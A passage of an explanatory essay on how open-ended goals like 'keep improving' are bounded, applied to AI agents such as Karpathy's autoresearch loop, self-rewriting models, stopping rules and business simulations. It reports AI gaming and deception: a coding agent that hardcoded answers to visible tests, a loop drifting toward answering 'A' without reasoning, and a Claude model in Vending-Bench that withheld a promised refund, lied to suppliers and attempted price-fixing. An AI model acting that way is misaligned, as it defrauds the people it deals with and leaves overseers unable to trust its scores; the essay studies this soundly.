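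It is still hard to tell a constrained maximizer from someone who weighs the cost, because both may stop at the same place, especially when money is short. A larger budget would reveal the difference. If the board gives the clinic another $50,000 with no instructions, a constrained maximizer spends all of it on waiting times, while a manager who weighs costs might finally repair the roof. The advice to founders in 2022 is informative here because investors asked companies with plenty of cash to spend less of it.

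The answer can also differ between levels of an organization. Schmidtz treats the philosopher David Gauthier's form of constrained maximizing as a way of pursuing a narrow goal within self-imposed limits. In a company, a board may weigh growth against everything else and then give the growth team a fixed budget. The team is a constrained maximizer because it gets as many users as it can for the money, and its budget reflects the board's bounded goal. But if the board has overlooked something, the team has no reason to take it into account.

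### When people break the limits

All of this assumes that the limits affect what people do. Wells Fargo had rules against opening accounts without permission, and thousands of its employees opened them anyway. Mark Zuckerberg publicly rejected the Bosworth memo after BuzzFeed News published it. Punishments and apologies are evidence that people recognized a norm, but they don't show that it had much influence on what anyone did beforehand.

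Aristotle tells of a man in Sicily who bought up all the iron from the mines. When merchants came to buy, he was the only seller, and he made a profit of 200% without raising the price much. Dionysius, the ruler, thought the scheme harmed his own interests and ordered the man to leave, but let him keep the money. So there was a limit on how people could make money in Sicily, but it would not have deterred anyone who already planned to leave.

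A penalty can even turn a limit into a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who had felt they shouldn't keep the staff waiting apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy. In terms of the clinic table, an option that had been outside *C* became available for a small fee.

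A scandal doesn't show that a limit never worked. A rule that works the way Bratman describes removes options before people seriously consider them, so its successes leave little evidence. For example, there is usually no record of a banker not thinking of forging a signature. To judge the rule, we would need to know how many people had the same quota and the same opportunity to cheat but stayed honest.

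The bounded reading is about what the principal asked for, so the meaning of a broken limit also depends on what the principal knew and how they responded. Suppose a clerk forges a signature to make a sale. If the manager finds out and cancels the sale, the limit was part of the request and the clerk ignored it. But if the manager suspects the forgery and still counts the sale and pays the bonus, the clerk has good reason to think the real request was for sales by any means.

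Drivers make the same kind of judgment about speed limits. If the posted limit is 60 and the police stop only people who drive faster than 70, most drivers soon treat 70 as the limit. The posted limit still matters, because a driver who crashes at 68 may be held responsible in court for speeding.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from before a scandal, while the results still look good. A bank that cuts its sales quota after the first few reports of fake accounts is giving up revenue to protect its customers. So is a company that drops a successful way of gaining users because it misleads people. If the principal acts only after a regulator or reporter finds out, the limit may have come from them and may last only as long as they keep watching.

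## AI agents told to keep improving or keep growing

An AI agent can work on a mandate all night while its principal sleeps, whereas a factory team goes home at the end of its shift. In March 2026, AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program for this kind of unattended work. It gives an agent the code that trains a small language model and lets the agent experiment with that code on its own.

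The agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. Then it tries something else. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 in a night.

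In one early run, the agent did 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a 2.8% improvement. At five minutes each, the experiments would take ten and a half hours, the length of the session log that adlrocha points to in *Auto-research*. In a longer run of about 700 experiments over two days, the agent found about 20 useful changes to code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Together, the changes cut training time by 11% on a benchmark he used.

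### What Karpathy's instructions limit

The agent's instructions are in a file called program.md, which Karpathy wrote in ordinary English. Sorted by the four limits that a goal may lack, they look like this:

| Kind of limit | In program.md |
|---|---|
| End date | None |
| Ceiling on the result | None; the goal is the lowest score the agent can get |
| Effort and means | Five minutes of training per experiment, one editable file, no new software packages, no changes to the data or the scoring code. No limit on the number of experiments |
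| Competing aims | Simple code and reasonable use of memory |

The preference for simple code means the agent has to weigh a better score against added complexity. A tiny improvement probably isn't worth keeping if it adds 20 lines of ugly code, but the agent should always keep a change that removes code without hurting the score. Apart from this preference, the file describes constrained maximizing quite precisely.

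Karpathy's instructions give the agent no criterion for stopping the loop. In a passage headed "NEVER STOP", which the coding-tool company Verdent quotes in its guide, he tells the agent not to ask whether it should continue and to keep working "until you are manually stopped". If it runs out of ideas, it has to think harder. Fortune (2026), drawing on an article by the analyst Janakiram MSV, incorrectly reported that the instructions include a stopping criterion. The mistake probably comes from the file's only time limits, which apply to single experiments and include a rule to abandon any that takes more than ten minutes.

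Karpathy's reason for the rule is that the person may be asleep, and an agent that stops at one in the morning to ask a question would leave an expensive computer idle until morning. He expects users to wake up, read the log and decide what to do next. So a person normally ends the search after one night, even though the instructions would allow it to go on for a year. But the agent will keep running experiments until then, even if the last 60 yield nothing.

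### How other developers end the loop

Developers who adapted the idea have made different choices about stopping. One developer's version, also called *autoresearch*, has stricter instructions than Karpathy's. The agent may never decide that its work is "good enough", and it must change direction when the score plateaus. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where an agent invents statistical models that are easy to interpret, a program sends the agent the word "Continue" whenever it stops. The user ends the search, typically after 50 to 200 rounds.

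Others kept Karpathy's tone but let the agent stop. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which concerns AI tools for doctors, the instructions repeat much of his wording, but the ban on stopping lasts only until the agent reaches a preset number of rounds. The agent in *EnvOpt* (2026) has to treat its first improvement as the start of the job, but it has a spending budget and finishes by writing a report when it runs out of money or ideas. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the agent must at every turn either propose another experiment or end the research with a written conclusion.

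The most complete set of stopping rules is in *AgentDisCo* (2026), where an agent improves a search system. The agent stops when the system's average score reaches 9, when five rounds in a row fail to beat the best version, or after 20 rounds. The score of 9 is an ordinary aspiration level, and the other two rules cover the case where the agent can't reach it.

Developers can also be stricter about what counts as an improvement. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), which applies Karpathy's method to mobile phone networks, the agent keeps a change only if it improves the score by more than 0.0005. The researchers chose that margin by repeating identical runs and measuring how much the score varied. They also limited the agent to exploring six families of designs.

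A margin like this matters more the longer a loop runs. Suppose an agent makes 100 useless edits, and the score varies a little by chance each time. The first edit has a one-in-two chance of beating the original, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating everything before it, and so on. The expected number of new records is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

By morning, the log would therefore show about four improvements even though the agent had improved nothing.

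### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

A developer supplied the score in all these loops. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models decide what counted as better and when to stop.

Stroganov gave each of six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot follows in every conversation) and tools for rewriting it. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. He ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs.

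Models told to create a better version of themselves, with "better" left for them to define, declared themselves finished in 7 of 18 runs. Models told to make themselves happier declared themselves finished in 9 of 18 runs, and models whose instructions gave no goal did so in 15 of 18.

Stroganov also checked whether the changes made under the improvement instruction had helped. For a sample of them, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

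| Model | Finished, no goal | Finished, told to improve | Drafts rejected (all runs) | New prompt better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% | Not tested |
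| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. This is true of the two Claude models, which always stopped, usually within three rounds. But the word "better" in the instruction seems to have made a large difference to the other four models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal and in only 1 of 12 when told to improve.

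Part of that difference may arise because the models with no goal were told they could declare themselves finished at once, which made stopping an obviously acceptable answer. Each cell also had only three runs, and Grok-4's improvement runs ended at round 18 or 19 because they hit a technical limit.

GPT-4o hardly ever stopped. Stroganov extended one of its improvement runs by hand to 101 rounds, and it still hadn't finished. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words were new each round. In round 50, for instance, GPT-4o kept the prompt's eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a significant improvement. In the blind test, the judge couldn't reliably detect a difference from any of the 20 changes sampled from GPT-4o's improvement runs.

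GPT-5.1 did worse. The judge preferred its old prompts more than twice as often as its new ones. The prompts had grown from about 800 words to 2,400, and the answers had become wordier and less concrete. The loop had no step that would have given the model this feedback. The first prompt a model wrote beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, adopted only 25 of the 88 prompts it drafted. A model that never rejects its own drafts gets little indication that it has finished, so accepting every draft and failing to finish plausibly go together. But Gemini-3 Pro rejected far more drafts than Grok-4 and finished much less often, so the link doesn't always hold.

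The Claude models' early stops look sensible, since most of their gains came from the first change and their six later changes had mixed results. But nobody tested whether ten more rounds would have produced something better. Stopping after one round would work poorly in a search like Karpathy's, where useful changes were found over two days.

### A stopping rule based on evidence

If a score has a maximum, a long search must eventually gain less per round. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove this for agents that repeatedly revise their own work. An agent that starts at 77% accuracy can gain at most 23 percentage points, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must shrink towards zero. The researchers found such a slowdown in 401 real AI-assisted programming sessions, and a similar one among programmers who worked before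 AI tools existed. They also suggest that an agent could delay the slowdown by building better tools for itself, though they haven't tested this.

Shrinking gains don't make an agent stop. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, propose a rule that does. It applies to any loop that tests each proposed change on a fixed set of questions with right and wrong answers, and it works as follows:

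1. The user picks the smallest gain per round that is worth having, ε. In the main experiments it is 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy.
2. In each round, the rule compares the current version with the proposed one on every question. Let *X* be 1 if the proposal corrects an answer, −1 if it spoils one, and 0 if nothing changes.
3. For every question, the rule multiplies a running tally by 1 + λ(ε − *X*), where λ is a number between 0 and ½ that sets how strongly each answer counts. The tally grows when proposals fall short of ε and shrinks when they do better.
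4. A new tally starts at 1 in every round, alongside the older ones.
5. The loop stops when any tally reaches 1 ÷ δ. With δ = 0.05, that means 20.
6. The user gets back the version that the system had just before the largest tally began.

Suppose there are 200 questions and λ stays at 0.4, one of the values that Yin and colleagues tried. One round then multiplies a tally by these amounts:

| What the proposal does | Change in accuracy | Tally multiplied by |
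|---|---|---|
| Corrects 10 answers, spoils 2 | +4 points | 0.027 |
| Corrects 3, spoils 3 | None | 1.32 |
| Changes nothing | None | 2.22 |
| Corrects 1, spoils 5 | −2 points | 7.15 |

Suppose the first round brings the four-point gain and the next four rounds change nothing. The tally started in round 1 falls to 0.027 and then recovers to only 0.66. The tally started in round 2 doesn't include the first round's gain, so it reaches 2.22⁴ ≈ 24. The loop stops after round 5 and returns the version from round 1.

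Something very close to this happened on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions. The system was allowed 40 rounds, but the rule stopped it after round 4 and returned the version from round 1. Stopping early used 91.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On 1,400 new questions, the round 1 version got 82.43% right, compared with 82.00% for the version chosen after all 40 rounds. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the other 36 rounds produced no measurable improvement.

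The savings can come with a larger drop in score. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the version returned on SearchQA scored one point lower than the full run's, a difference close to statistical significance. On OfficeQA, the rule saved 48.4% of the tokens and the score was 1.16 points lower, but the test was too small to show whether that loss was real.

A stopping rule should also let a loop continue while it is still making progress. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the rule never stopped the loop. The mathematical guarantee is weaker. If every round were worth running, the loop would run for at least 20 rounds on average before the rule stopped it by mistake, which isn't long if 40 were planned. The method also assumes that gains stay small once they become small, so it could stop a system just before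 it found a new approach.

The user still has to choose ε, which works like the price that separates a clinic manager who weighs costs from one who spends the whole budget. A company should set ε higher if each round costs $1,000 than if it costs $1. Setting ε gives the mandate to keep improving a stopping point without specifying how good the final result must be.

### Higher scores, worse results

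On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early also avoided a cheat. If left to run, the system would have adopted an instruction in round 16 to answer "A" without any reasoning, and its score would have jumped because "A" was correct unusually often. The rule, which could not detect cheating, had already stopped the loop at round 8 because little was improving.

A long series of accepted changes can make an agent worse even when it isn't cheating. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a simple construction. Imagine an agent with six tasks and a test that counts only answers given within a time limit. The first version gets all six right, but too slowly to score. Each later version answers one more task quickly, but gets another one wrong:

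| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Score within the time limit | Tasks it can really do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Anyone who looked only at the timed score would accept every change, and the agent would end up able to do half as much as before. The same result holds for any even number of tasks. The proof shows that such a decline can happen, though not how often it does, and this is a problem for the idea that a loop is safe if every step is an improvement. Moser and colleagues recommend using the short test day to day and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

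Karpathy's five-minute training runs carry the same risk, since a change that helps a model learn quickly at first could hold it back later. He in effect followed the recommendation from the proof by testing the changes from the two-day run on a larger model that trained for longer, and they still helped.

Automated tests can also miss a lot in software. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, one visible test might check sorting and another grouping, while a hidden test would require both at once.

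Every model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for bigger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

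Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That seems too strong, because an agent can also fail the hidden tests without cheating, if it writes parts that don't fit together. Either way, a perfect score on the visible tests is weak evidence that the program is finished.

More rounds didn't reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. The researchers also tried Karpathy's method of keeping the best version so far. Of the three methods they compared, it produced the largest gap with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it did better than the most elaborate method with OpenCode, another agent. So an agent that keeps improving a program against the same tests may be moving further from what its principal wanted, and neither will be able to tell from the score.

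### Keeping several aims in balance

Better tests wouldn't solve every problem, because some mandates require an agent to balance multiple aims over time. BioBlue, a set of simple tests that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, checks whether language models can do this.

In one kind of test, the model has to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. In another, it collects two goods and should keep gathering both, because each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last. The models usually understood the task and began well. In many of the longer runs, they later began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the others, and they rarely recovered.

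This pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on competing aims to limit an agent. The models had those aims in their instructions and had acted on them earlier in the same run, so good behavior early in a run doesn't guarantee good behavior later. But the tests were repetitive and abstract, and some runs went well to the end. A model in such a test may partly be copying its own recent moves, which would be less likely in work that gives it new information every day.

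In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. The model was poor at maximizing profit, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It also let people talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

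Later models pursued profit much harder. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The model had told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to pay it. It had also lied to suppliers to get better prices and, in a version with several competing agents, tried to fix prices with its rivals.

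The instructions in this simulation told the agent to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so an agent that cheats a customer under them hasn't mistaken a bounded goal for an unlimited one. A human manager given the same instructions would still assume that the law applied. The model had also sometimes referred to its surroundings as a simulation, so it might have paid a real customer. Relying on that would be risky, though, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could do real damage.

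The two cases used different models and differently worded goals, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the wording. A useful follow-up would give the same agent the same business twice, telling it once to maximize its balance and once to make a decent living.

### What developers tell their models

The companies that build these models have written guidance for open-ended work. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says that an agent on a long-running task should work only within a scope that a person has agreed to. The scope must cover which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including the time and money it uses), and when it must stop to ask. It must also include a shutdown timer or something similar, so that the agent's work ends at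 a set point unless a person renews it.

Under those rules, an instruction to keep growing the business would be incomplete. The agent and its principal would first have to agree on limits, including a budget and an end date. Karpathy's "never stop" instruction would also need at least a timer.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five broad values. Faithfulness to what people intend now comes first, and a person's instructions are normally the best evidence of that intent. This fits the bounded reading, because it treats the wording of a mandate as a sign of what someone wants. It also depends more on the model's judgment, because an agent can follow someone's intentions only if it can work out what they are, whereas a timer works even if the agent misunderstands its principal.

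Anthropic addresses stopping more directly in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits. But if no human seems to know that a process is still running, or if more and more activity is going into a question that is already settled, Claude may bring the work to an orderly close or ask for human attention. GPT-4o's 101 rounds of new adjectives would be an example of the second case.

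Such documents describe the behavior the companies are aiming for. Training may not produce it, and the person writing the instructions can tell the model to do otherwise, as Karpathy did.

### Limits that people bring with them

There are two views about how much of this an agent can work out for itself. On one view, it is safe to give people such a mandate mainly because they bring their own limits. An employee told to keep improving a website gets tired and has other tasks. Her manager complains about the cost, and her colleagues lose patience with repeated redesigns. Her instructions don't need to include any of these limits. Karpathy opens his description of autoresearch by joking about the days when humans did research in between eating and sleeping, neither of which an agent needs to do.

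Low costs make the difference larger. Suppose another night of experiments costs $30 in computing, while a week of an engineer's work costs $3,000. A manager would want a good reason before approving the engineer's week, but might let the agent run every night out of habit. As with the clinic's waiting times, a mandate limited only by cost will expand when the work gets cheap.

The opposing view is that models can infer the limits because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who worked within them. A capable model can tell that someone who asks it to keep improving an essay doesn't expect a thousand drafts. The Claude models in Stroganov's study stopped without a budget, a target or tiredness to make them stop, saying they could find no evidence that further changes would help. More capable models should also be better at guessing the larger plan that a mandate serves,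 especially if they can read the company's other documents.

This second view is probably right about what capable models can do, but the evidence that they do it reliably is weak. Under identical instructions, one model stopped after a round or two and another was still going after 101. The person giving the instructions can't easily predict whether an agent will stop, and an update may change its behavior. BioBlue adds that a model can understand a limit and later stop following it. These experiments mostly involved models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the business simulation suggests that they can also become better at pursuing a careless instruction.

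To infer a limit, an agent also needs information that it may not have. However intelligent it is, an agent that sees only a training script and a score can't know that the electricity bill has doubled, or that its principal needs the computer for something else on Monday.

The two views therefore recommend much the same practice, at least for now. The stopping rules in *AgentDisCo* take three lines to write, and a limit that is too tight does little harm, because the principal can read the report and restart the agent. A missing limit does more harm when the agent can affect people outside the experiment. Karpathy's agent works on one file, and the worst likely result of its instructions is a wasted night. A sales agent needs more limits, so its principal might tell it to look for new customers until Friday, spend no more than $2,000, email nobody twice, promise nothing the company can't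 deliver, and stop early if two days of work bring in fewer than five replies.
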